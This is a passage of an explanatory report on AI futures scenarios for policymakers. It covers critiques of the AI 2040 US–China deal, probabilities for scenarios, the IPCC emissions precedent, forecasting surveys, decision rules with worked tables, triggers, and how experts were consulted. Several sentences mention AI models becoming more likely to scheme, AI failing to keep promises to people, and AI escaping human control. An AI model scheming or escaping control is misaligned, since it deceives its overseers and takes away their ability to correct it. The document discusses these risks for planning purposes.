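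The writers also had to explain why the pause doesn't last longer, and Alexander gives several reasons. Arms-control agreements tend to break down after years or decades, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on modest hardware. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of its chips. The team calculated that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The pace of the story therefore follows from estimates that readers can dispute.

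Critics raised doubts about nearly every row. The first row assumes that by 2028 American politicians will think about AI much as the authors do. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this unlikely and said an obvious alternative was missing, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Candidates might well propose this as they compete to look tough on an unpopular industry.

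China's consent is also in doubt. In the story, China signs because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists many fields where China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident government might not believe that a gap of a few months threatens its survival. A defender of the plan concedes that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but points out that it would strengthen America's, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. Other critics in Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expect China to insist on equality and America to insist on staying ahead, leaving no terms both could accept.

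If the two countries did sign, they would need a way to settle disputes. In a passage about 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout and threaten until they agree. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, agreements exist largely to replace this kind of bargaining with procedures, and governments would hesitate to sign one without them. The stakes would be high, because under the plan each side could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own in doing so. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because radar can detect missiles, whereas the trigger here might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a training method is dangerous. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still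 considered the loose arrangement better than none.

One critic in a discussion with the AI Futures Project responded to the story with a rival one. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that the company's model has become subtly smarter. The American agency in charge has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an offshore data centre was harming fish. By the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the technique makes models more likely to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and an environmental conference. The critic concluded that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas.

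A rival storyline is an effective form of criticism because it applies the same test as the storyline it criticizes. This one involves only an understaffed agency, with no villain or implausible event. The AI Futures Project thought that dismantling the chip industry might be as good as Plan A or better. But one weakness it saw was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had many.

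The later rows involve technical doubts. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI will be of little help in enforcing the deal at the time it has to start, and asks why the AI systems of 2035 should keep promises they make to people. Another commenter thought it impossible to run millions of systems at the level of top human experts for years without somebody producing superintelligence or losing control. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70 per cent a year. Mowshowitz reports that critics consider this much too fast, but one of them, Shakeel Hashim, added that slower growth would hardly affect the recommendations. It would matter mostly to readers such as the labour ministry, which would want to know whether clerks lose their jobs in 2033 or 2045.

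Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, objected to its overall form under the title "Selective Optimism". The story mixes things to aim for with things included for realism, and readers can't easily tell them apart. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Ngo also wanted to remove all the dates, because readers would fix on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have complained if there were none. Writers could meet both concerns by counting years from the deal ("year 3", "year 8"). This would keep the order and length of the steps, which matter more to the plan than the calendar year.

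The team's side has also estimated some of the risks, in a reply quoted beneath Mowshowitz's survey. It gives about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project reaches AI better than top human experts before 2040 without detection, and about a 50 per cent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then. On these estimates, even if both countries sign, there is about an even chance that events depart from the storyline before its end. A government might still prefer the deal to an unregulated race, but it would need to know what happens if the deal fails in, say, 2034, when the world would have far more chips than when the two countries signed.

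## Plausibility, probability and decisions

Most scenario writers refuse to give probabilities and say only that their scenarios are plausible. The estimate that a deal like the one in *AI 2040* has about an even chance of weakening or dissolving is an exception. A labour ministry that has to divide one retraining budget among several plausible scenarios needs to know what "plausible" rules out, and whether it can decide how to divide the money without probabilities.

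### What plausibility adds to possibility

A scenario is *possible* if it breaks no law of logic or physics. This includes scenarios that no ministry should prepare for, such as every AI company voluntarily shutting down next month. A *plausible* scenario also needs an explanation, based on what people know today, of how the world could get there, and the explanation must be good enough that a sensible person wouldn't dismiss it.

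*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the emission scenarios that the newest climate models will use. It calls a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood" of occurring. This definition makes plausibility a judgement about probability, with a single threshold that is not given a number. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues) describes a scenario method from Oxford in which a good scenario is "plausible, not probable". The two views are compatible if "not probable" only means that a scenario can be useful without being likely.

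Whether a likelihood is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes. A picnic organiser can ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of hail, but the operator of a nuclear power station can't ignore the same chance of a meltdown. A defence ministry and a labour ministry might therefore disagree about whether a take-off by 2030 is plausible, even if they agree completely about the technology.

A scenario's plausibility can also depend on an assumption. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge the plausibility of their scenarios as if climate change did no damage, because other researchers calculate the damage afterwards. This assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios. The British AI scenarios are likewise plausible only if the government adopts no new policy.

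Modellers can turn part of the judgement into routine checks. The IAMC, a consortium of teams that model energy and climate policy, publishes criteria for vetting scenarios. One check compares a scenario's emissions for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 with the historical record, and a scenario fails if it is off by more than 20 per cent. The IAMC grades concerns about future feasibility as ok, medium or high. A team working on AI could copy the historical check and reject any old scenario whose AI systems in 2026 are much weaker than those in use. That would catch outdated scenarios, but it can't distinguish between two scenarios that match for 2026 and differ for 2030.

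Someone therefore still has to judge which scenarios are plausible. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, a critical post from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the priorities of a small research community determine the scenarios on which major policy decisions rest. Van Vuuren and colleagues sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people and put them through open review, but they concede that plausibility is subjective, that views of it change, and that the real future may lie outside the range of their scenarios.

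### Why only ranges can have probabilities

An exact storyline has almost no chance of coming true, for the reason given earlier about long chains of events. The same is true of an exact number. If a scenario has AI agents doing 43.0 per cent of routine office work in December 2030, the probability of that figure is close to zero, as it is for 42.9 or 43.1. But people can sensibly argue about how likely a range is, such as 30 to 60 per cent.

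The probabilities of a set of ranges add up to 100 per cent only if the ranges do not overlap and together cover every outcome, as "under 30", "30 to 60" and "over 60" do. The five British scenarios do not meet these conditions. GO-Science states that they are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will mix elements of several or move from one to another. A world that looks like *Slow Burn* until 2028 and like *Take-Off* in 2030 would count towards both scenarios, while a world unlike any of the five would be left out.

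One way round this is to ask which scenario the world of 2030 will resemble most. Every outcome then fits one of the scenarios, although people may disagree about which. Another is to assign probabilities to particular events rather than to the scenarios. In a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, the organisers constructed four scenarios set in 2030, and teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then answered forecasting questions. About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. The organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little new information could change them a lot.

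### The case against numbers

People who want scenarios without probabilities argue that nobody can ground the numbers in evidence, that ungrounded numbers mislead, and that any number will draw attention to one scenario at the expense of the rest.

The first step rests on the lack of a track record, since 2030 will happen only once. Ramirez and colleagues hold the strongest view, that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who are more moderate, see value in calculating probabilities for future emissions but object that such studies depend on methods and judgements that much of the field does not share. They leave the question to later research.

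The usual reply is that readers will assign their own probabilities if the writers don't. An official who reads five scenarios and spends nothing on one of them has treated it as too unlikely to matter. An example comes from Ramirez and colleagues themselves, who use the term "ghost scenario" for the unstated future on which an organisation's strategy rests. At Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, the executives' ghost scenario largely continued current trends, with AI moderately disrupting employment. Unum's planners wrote three alternatives to it for 2040, varying how far AI displaces workers and how much the government intervenes. The ghost scenario had no stated probability, but basing a strategy on one future means giving that future nearly all the weight.

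This reply shows that weights exist but leaves open whether experts have better ones. Experts have predicted AI poorly, so their advantage there may be small. But a ministry that has never thought about its weights is unlikely to do better.

The worry about misleading numbers is also reasonable. "14 per cent" looks like a measurement, and people repeat it without saying who made the estimate or how far the estimates differed. Readers also interpret probability words such as "unlikely" very differently. But leaving out the numbers can mislead too. If five scenarios get chapters of equal length, a reader may conclude that they are equally likely, which the designers may not believe. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for one scenario with emissions "as high as plausible" and another with warming as low as plausible. They expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between.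 This roughly ranks the seven scenarios by probability, so a reader who treats them all alike has misunderstood the set.

The choice of scenarios also implies weights, because a scenario that the team leaves out gets no weight. Readers can't easily tell whether the team thought an omitted scenario was improbable or just less useful. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left harmless open models out of its set because it thought that scenario was less useful.

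The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. A ministry told that slow progress is 60 per cent likely and take-off 5 per cent may plan for slow progress and ignore the other scenarios. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable, seemingly probable futures, and think that planning for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

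Strictly speaking, this objection is to bad decisions rather than to probabilities. A homeowner buys fire insurance because a small chance of a huge loss can justify a large expense. A ministry could treat take-off the same way, though it would still need some idea of the chance to know how much to spend. But the objection is about how officials behave, which can't be settled by logic. Testing it requires experiments that compare what people do after reading scenarios with and without numbers.

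### The climate precedent

Climate researchers debated whether to assign probabilities to scenarios a quarter of a century ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 emission scenarios in four families and gave none of them a probability. Across these scenarios, several climate models projected between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100.

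Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that a government could not tell from that range whether 5.8 degrees was a serious danger or a remote one, and would treat the two cases very differently. If the experts declined to estimate the odds, he argued, people who knew less would do it for them.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but emissions depend on how societies and technologies develop, which cannot be repeated. Probabilities from experts, they said, would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious opinion. Their position is strongest when the reader helps decide the outcome, since a probability for a government's future emissions is partly a guess about what that government will do after reading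 it. Conditional probabilities, such as the probability of more than three degrees of warming if current policies stay in force, avoid some of this difficulty.

The IPCC scenarios that followed also had no probabilities, so later events give some indication of who was right. RCP8.5, the highest scenario of the next generation, involved high population growth and a nearly tenfold increase in coal use. *Solar, wind, and EVs have knocked out a doomsday climate scenario*, a news article reposted by Scientist Rebellion, traces its early history. A 2010 paper placed RCP8.5 at the 90th percentile of plausible emissions and cautioned that the pathways were not forecasts. Many researchers and journalists still called it "business as usual", meaning the course the world would take if nobody acted. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading because it presented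 a worst case as the most likely outcome.

By 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model. The three older scenarios gave 4.6 to 4.9 degrees of warming by 2100, and the new one gave 3.3. He also compared RCP8.5's successor with the path set by current policies, which is about 1.7 degrees cooler. Progress in cutting emissions probably accounts for 0.7 degrees of the difference, and the remaining degree comes from a baseline that was never particularly likely.

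Schneider was right that readers would supply their own weights, and here they chose bad ones. But the history supports his remedy less than it first appears to. RCP8.5 was placed at the 90th percentile from the start, which is close to a likelihood label, and readers still misunderstood it. Its role as a world without climate policy probably mattered more, since people naturally read such a world as the default. The new set has no scenarios without climate policy, but it does have a "medium" scenario in which policies stay as they were in 2025, and Van Vuuren and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as the most likely.

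The misunderstanding also had political consequences. Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reported that the IPCC would probably drop the old high scenario from its next assessment. According to E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, a social media post then denounced the scenario's projections as "climate alarmism", while climate scientists said that the public had widely misunderstood its history and purpose. The IPCC (2023) had repeated in a workshop report that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, but readers easily miss such a disclaimer when a worst case has been treated as the default for years.

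The low end of the range has also become implausible. When researchers wrote the previous set of climate scenarios, a future in which warming never exceeds 1.5 degrees was plausible, but it no longer is because emissions did not fall after 2020. It took about a decade for the scenarios at both ends of the range to become implausible. This will probably happen much sooner with AI scenarios, so a judgement of plausibility should include the date it was made.

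### Who puts numbers on AI scenarios

Most of the AI exercises follow Grübler and Nakicenovic in not assigning probabilities to scenarios. GO-Science leaves out likelihoods because, it argues, more data or calculation can resolve risk but not uncertainty. This seems too strong, since the office replaced its first set of scenarios largely because of new data on AI capabilities. Hobbs and colleagues call all four of their trajectories plausible, and the OECD offers them as a baseline for analysis. If nobody can rule out a plateau or an acceleration, each has more than a negligible chance, but a planner can't tell whether that chance is 3 per cent or 40 per cent.

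The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, asks for numerical estimates. Its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Participants estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to be the closest match to the world of 2030.

In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the *moderate* one, it can run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can do basic tasks around the home. In the *rapid* one, AI outperforms every software engineer and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, gives the figures for the slow scenario:

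| Group | Participants | Slow | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 61% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 55% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 59% |

The economists split their 61 per cent into 47 per cent for the moderate scenario and 14 per cent for the rapid one. Because the question asks for the closest match, the rapid scenario also covers anything more extreme, including AI systems that escape human control. The British *Take-Off* scenario describes a narrower and stranger world, so the 14 per cent is not an estimate of its probability.

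The groups' forecasts for the pace of progress are close. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement about the economic effects of capable AI. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in 2050, with about half of the fall due to AI. The economists' range for the 2050 figure, meant to contain the true value with 80 per cent probability, runs from 45.5 to 61 per cent. Even if the labour ministry knew that the rapid scenario was coming, it would not know whether to expect a small decline or a steep one.

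The survey also included questions about policies within the scenarios, the kind of conditional question that Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask. Economists thought that support for retraining would raise participation in the rapid scenario by one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people. Almost 72 per cent favoured it, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance of becoming policy. METR (2025) and the Institute ran a smaller pilot study on an earlier causal step, asking whether AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI systems matched top researchers.

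Numbers of this sort are easily misreported. In 2025 the Institute reported that the experts on its regular panel, LEAP, gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. The experts had actually forecast what share of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. The Institute corrected its summary after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* challenged it, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording.

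The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ considerably from the probability that the rapid scenario will win the vote. One expert might think there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that the entire panel chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose it whatever happens, because people read the description differently. Both would answer 23, but the first gives the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance of winning the vote, while the second is sure that it will lose.

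The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later wave of the panel, from April and May 2026. Its results are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a median date of 2050. Since a median date implies a 50 per cent chance by then, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent, but people are likely to remember the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

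The panel forecasts AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale whose levels don't overlap. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24 per cent to one like that of agriculture, and 11 per cent to one like the rise of humans. The superforecasters' most common answer moved up one level in nine months, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The weights given to AI scenarios therefore go out of date about as quickly as the scenarios themselves.

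The median expert in that wave of the panel survey expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. With more than seven months of the year left, the forecast already looked too low.

### Choosing with and without weights

The labour ministry can *act early* by starting a large retraining programme now, *wait* until layoffs begin, or *adapt* by running a small programme that it can expand quickly. The scores below are invented. They combine costs and benefits, and higher is better.

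| Option | Slow | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wait | 8 | 5 | −10 |
| Adapt | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In a stress test, the ministry examines one row at a time. It can learn without any probabilities that waiting is excellent if progress slows and disastrous in a take-off, but the test doesn't settle whether avoiding the disaster is worth giving up the 8 points in the slow world.

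*Minimax regret*, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does give an answer. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets in that scenario. In a take-off, adapting scores 2 and acting early scores 5, so adapting has a regret of 3. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

| Option | Regret in slow | Regret in continued | Regret in take-off | Largest regret |
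|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Adapt | 2 | 0 | 3 | **3** |

The rule favours adapting, and nobody had to estimate the chance of a take-off. But the team still weighted the scenarios implicitly when it chose which ones to include as columns. If it had left out take-off as implausible, the largest regrets would be 4, 1 and 2, and the rule would favour waiting.

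The ministry's choice can also depend on which options are listed. If the ministry adds an emergency plan that scores −5, 0 and 7, the plan's largest regret is 13, so the ministry would never choose it. But the plan raises the best score in a take-off to 7, which raises the regret of adapting in that scenario to 5. The largest regret of acting early stays at 4, so the rule now favours acting early. Many decision theorists consider it a serious defect that an option nobody wants can change the choice, and a ministry that uses the rule should at least check whether adding or removing an option changes its decision.

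The alternative is to multiply each score by the probability of its scenario and add up the results, which gives the expected value.

| Weights (slow / continued / take-off) | Act early | Wait | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 35 / 5 | 4.75 | **6.05** | 5.80 |
| 55 / 35 / 10 | 4.80 | 5.15 | **5.60** |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 5.00 | 3.20 | **5.20** |
| Equal thirds | **5.00** | 1.00 | 4.67 |

Moving five percentage points from slow progress to take-off is enough to change the decision from waiting to adapting. The last two rows show weights that readers apply implicitly when they think they have avoided assigning any. Weighting the five British scenarios equally gives 40% to slow progress (two scenarios), 40% to continued progress (two) and 20% to take-off (one). Weighting the three trajectories equally gives each a third and leads to a different decision.

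The ministry doesn't need to tell a 5 per cent chance of take-off from a 10 per cent one, which opponents of probabilities could rightly say nobody can do. If the probability of continued progress stays at 35 per cent, adapting is best whenever the chance of take-off is between about 7 and 26 per cent. An official who says 10 per cent and a colleague who says 20 can therefore agree on the budget while still disagreeing about AI.

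The same approach makes the Institute's survey usable despite the mismatch between scenarios. If the ministry accepts the economists' 39 per cent for slow progress, adapting beats waiting as long as take-off has more than about a 1.5 per cent chance. With the superforecasters' 45 per cent, the threshold is about 3 per cent. The ministry can therefore leave open how much of the "rapid" category is a true take-off. The scores are a bigger worry. If waiting scored −100 in a take-off instead of −10, the threshold between waiting and adapting in the 35 per cent case would drop from 7 per cent to about 1 per cent. An office using the lower score could therefore choose to adapt because of a chance of take-off that another office calls negligible.

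*Robust decision-making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, builds a whole procedure on this reversal. The analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast:

1. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures on a computer, varying everything uncertain, such as the speed of layoffs, the length of courses and the number of clerks who sign up.
2. They search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail. It might fail whenever layoffs peak within 18 months and courses take longer than a year.
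3. They work out how likely those conditions would have to be before a different plan was better.
4. They change the plan to deal with the failures, for example by shortening the courses, and start again.

Probabilities are used late in the analysis, as thresholds that people can compare with their own beliefs. The weak point is the computer model that links a plan to its results. Water planners have good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents change office employment. For now, a labour ministry would be testing its plan partly against its own guesses.

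A robust plan can also be mediocre. Adapting is never the sole best option in any column of the table, and a minister who happened to be right about slow progress would have done better by waiting. Sarma and colleagues accept this drawback. They want strategies that can change objectives, respond to surprises and survive shocks, and they doubt that fixed investments will be enough if AI develops faster than expected. But adapting's score of 2 in a take-off is right only if the ministry notices in time to expand its programme.

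### Signposts and triggers

A signpost is useful if it is much likelier in one scenario than in another. For example, a ministry might give weights of 60/35/5 to slower progress, continued progress and a take-off, which favour waiting. Its signpost is that AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own by the end of 2027. It gives this a 10 per cent chance if progress slows, 50 per cent if progress continues and 90 per cent in a take-off. If the signpost appears, multiplying each weight by its chance gives 6, 17.5 and 4.5, or about 21/63/16 when rescaled to add up to 100. Waiting then scores 3.2, while adapting and acting early both score about 5.4. If the signpost doesn't appear, the weights become about 75/24/1 and waiting remains the best choice.

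Rising unemployment among young clerks would be a poorer signpost for AI progress, because an ordinary recession could cause it in all three worlds.

A trigger also ties the observation to a response. The two that Sarma and colleagues propose, software projects of several weeks and AI systems doing more than half of AI research, need sharper definitions before an official could use them. The 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026 were for 50 per cent success, but in April the corresponding length for 80 per cent success was only 1.5 hours. This eightfold gap is three doublings, which take a year if task length doubles every four months and 21 months if it doubles every seven. If a ministry doesn't specify the success rate, officials could therefore disagree for a year or more about whether its trigger has been met.

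The phrase "more than half of AI research" is ambiguous. AI systems might write most of a company's code while people choose every experiment, and whether that counts as more than half depends on what one measures. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to monitor the automation of their research in a standard format, but expect laboratories to hesitate if their competitors disclose nothing. Industry commitments or a government-brokered agreement might overcome this reluctance.

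A ministry also should not base a trigger on one benchmark. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, after which the scores no longer reflect further progress. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators together, such as task length, results on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They consider an annual review too slow if transformative systems could arrive in the late 2020s.

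They also match the kind of evidence to the kind of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, funding for innovation should continue whatever the timeline, and workforce policy can respond to labour market effects such as displacement and productivity. This last recommendation is risky for a ministry whose retraining pilot takes two years. If it waits for layoffs before starting, the first clerks will finish their courses two years after the layoffs began. In that time, task length grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four, so the jobs the clerks trained for may also have changed.

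Two triggers would work better than one. When AI agents can complete office tasks of a stated length at a stated success rate, the ministry designs the courses, hires a few teachers and gets parliament's approval for a reserve fund. It releases the money only when vacancies for clerks fall by a stated amount. A false alarm at the first stage costs little, and the preparation means the second stage takes weeks instead of years. Each trigger needs a named official who must act by a set deadline and who has agreed to this beforehand, ideally while helping to write the scenarios.

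## Bringing experts, officials and the public into the exercise

One reason to involve people in a scenario exercise is to get decision-makers to use the result. An official is more likely to act on a trigger she helped to choose than on one she first reads about in a consultant's report. Another reason is to improve the content, because the organisers seldom know enough by themselves. A third is legitimacy, since people whose lives may change because of a decision have a claim to a say in it.

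The labour ministry would invite different people for each purpose. An insurance manager who has just bought AI agents can correct the dates in a storyline. The treasury official who controls the reserve fund may know nothing about AI, but she probably won't release the money if she distrusts the scenarios. Clerks and their unions also know a lot about office work, but their claim to be heard doesn't depend on it.

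David Cash and colleagues proposed a standard with the same three parts in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), a study of how science influences environmental policy. Information is *credible* if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, *salient* if it is relevant to users' decisions, and *legitimate* if the people concerned think its producers treated their differing values and interests fairly. Cash and colleagues warn that raising one can lower another. If the ministry lets unions and employers bargain over the unemployment figures, both may call the process fair, but economists will stop trusting the figures.

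### What participants can still change

How much influence participants have depends largely on when they join.

| When people join | What they can change | What the organisers have already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of uncertainties | The subjects that the scenarios cover | The question and the horizon |
| Choice of combinations | The worlds in the set | The list of uncertainties |
| Draft storylines | Causes, dates, missing actors and sometimes endings | Most of the set |
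| Finished scenarios | The policies that people draw from them | The scenarios |

Peer reviewers commented on the 2026 British scenarios early enough to change their structure. In response, GO-Science adjusted its critical uncertainties, for example by separating labour displacement from adoption.

For the 2023 set, GO-Science thanks 20 public bodies that contributed to its working group, steering group or workshops, including the Treasury and the Food Standards Agency. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's job centres, is not on the list, although one of the five scenarios, *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, is about AI putting people out of work. The 29 outside experts GO-Science names include eight from technology companies, six of them at Google DeepMind, but nobody from a trade union or an employers' association. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts, so its list of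 experts may be incomplete. Still, any influence clerks had on the workforce scenario was probably as members of the public who saw it after experts had written it.

### A panel that borrowed from Delphi

Experts' answers can converge over the anonymous rounds of a Delphi study for good or bad reasons. Suppose the ministry asks nine experts what share of clerical tasks AI agents will do by 2030, and they answer 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35, 60 and 70 per cent. Before the second round, everyone sees the median, 25, and the reasons for the two highest answers. If those reasons are good, some of the other experts should raise their estimates. If the two experts with the highest answers lower them to 35 because they are tired of explaining themselves, the group will seem to agree without having learned anything. The organiser therefore has to record the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

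In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But many of these experiments had students answer factual questions, so the results may not apply to experts on AI.

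The Centre for Future Generations describes its panel as only inspired by Delphi. It began inviting experts in July 2024, sent them a first draft in September and held feedback sessions in November. People who couldn't attend sent comments or spoke to the team by phone or video between January and April 2025. The panel had 20 members from universities, civil society and government, with expertise in subjects such as AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks.

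| | Full Delphi study | The Centre's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Experts do not know who gave which answer | Experts debated in online sessions and also sent written comments |
| Questions | The same for everyone | General questions, plus special ones for biosecurity experts and other specialists |
| Repetition | Experts see the group's answers and revise their own | Experts commented on drafts, with no repeated ratings |
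| Final decision | The organiser summarises the last round of answers | The Centre's staff grouped the comments and chose the changes |

This is closer to a review panel than to a Delphi study, and it suited the task because a storyline has hundreds of details and few people can judge all of them. An expert on Chinese AI policy can say whether a Chinese company would plausibly release an open model in 2027, but there is little point in asking her to rate a claim about bioweapons in repeated rounds, as a Delphi study would.

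The panel's clearest effect was the second ending of the arms-race scenario, in which the blocs settle into a long rivalry instead of going to war over Taiwan. A Delphi study that aimed for consensus might have produced a single compromise, such as "moderate tension", which would be less useful for planning than either ending. But it would have shown how many experts held each view, which is missing from the Centre's account.

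The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the panel independent of commercial interests. This probably helps the panel's legitimacy, but it reduces its credibility somewhat, because AI companies have the best evidence on how far they have automated their own research. Former employees can fill part of the gap, and the panel included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. GO-Science made the opposite choice in 2023 and consulted experts including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A ministry could instead take written evidence from companies and leave the choice of scenarios to people without a financial stake.

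The Centre's published list contains 18 names, not 20, and three of them are its own senior fellows. The Centre thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, for contributing several experts, but no one on the list has that affiliation. Readers therefore can't check whether anyone in China reviewed a scenario about an American-Chinese arms race. The Centre concedes that some perspectives may be missing and that some experts who had agreed to help could not take part throughout. It also made its last changes, including those prompted by DeepSeek's models, without another round of structured feedback.

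### The OECD's group and its interviews

The OECD set up a standing group instead of a panel for one project. Its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) describes a plan to take stock of risks and benefits, choose priorities, develop scenarios, look for gaps in governance and end with recommendations to governments. The group meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, mostly online, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Unlike the anonymous participants in a Delphi exercise, people in these meetings know who is speaking.

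Members of such a large group have little time to speak in meetings. The OECD lists 37 participants, including its own staff, for a September 2023 meeting, which it split into two sessions to suit different time zones. If each session lasted the usual 90 minutes, there were less than five minutes per person, before subtracting time for presentations. Much of the group's influence therefore comes through questionnaires and comments on drafts.

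Its first survey had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members rated each from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve if they had the political will. The OECD also calculated how much members disagreed about each item. It used items in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability to outline desirable and undesirable futures for a later scenario exercise.

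That filter makes sense when the aim is to find useful policies. It is less suitable for a stress test, because it removes dangers that experts consider grave but hard to do anything about, and a government may need to prepare for those. Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low score for actionability did not mean low priority. They also suggested the Oxford Process, in which people who disagree keep talking until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. That would suit a scenario team well, since the team could turn each side's position into a scenario.

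In March 2025 the group discussed a plan for what became the four trajectories of Hobbs and colleagues. The OECD summary records several objections:

- The scenarios differed only in how capable AI became. Several experts wanted to include geopolitics, adoption and governance, while others feared that more variables would make the scenarios impossible to compare.
- The target year was 2035, and experts thought that policymakers needed to know what could happen by 2030.
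- One of the three dimensions of capability was continual learning, and experts pointed out that regular updates to a model could have much the same effect.
- A plateau in capabilities would probably mean a collapse in AI investment, which the plan did not mention.

The published paper ends in 2030 and covers only capabilities, which fits a compromise from the meeting to start with the technology and add the social context later. Asking early was useful because changing the target year would have been much harder once the storylines existed.

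Hobbs and colleagues also interviewed experts. They asked how capable AI would be in 2030, what evidence supported or contradicted that view, and whether different abilities would improve together. The experts expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and digital assistance than in robotics or long-term planning, and were unsure whether current methods could overcome AI's weak memory. Two of the paper's variants, "Digital-Only AI" and "Forgetful AI", match these doubts. Interviewing experts separately prevents outspoken ones from dominating quieter ones, but they can't answer one another's arguments unless the interviewer relays them.

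### Economists with the technology already decided

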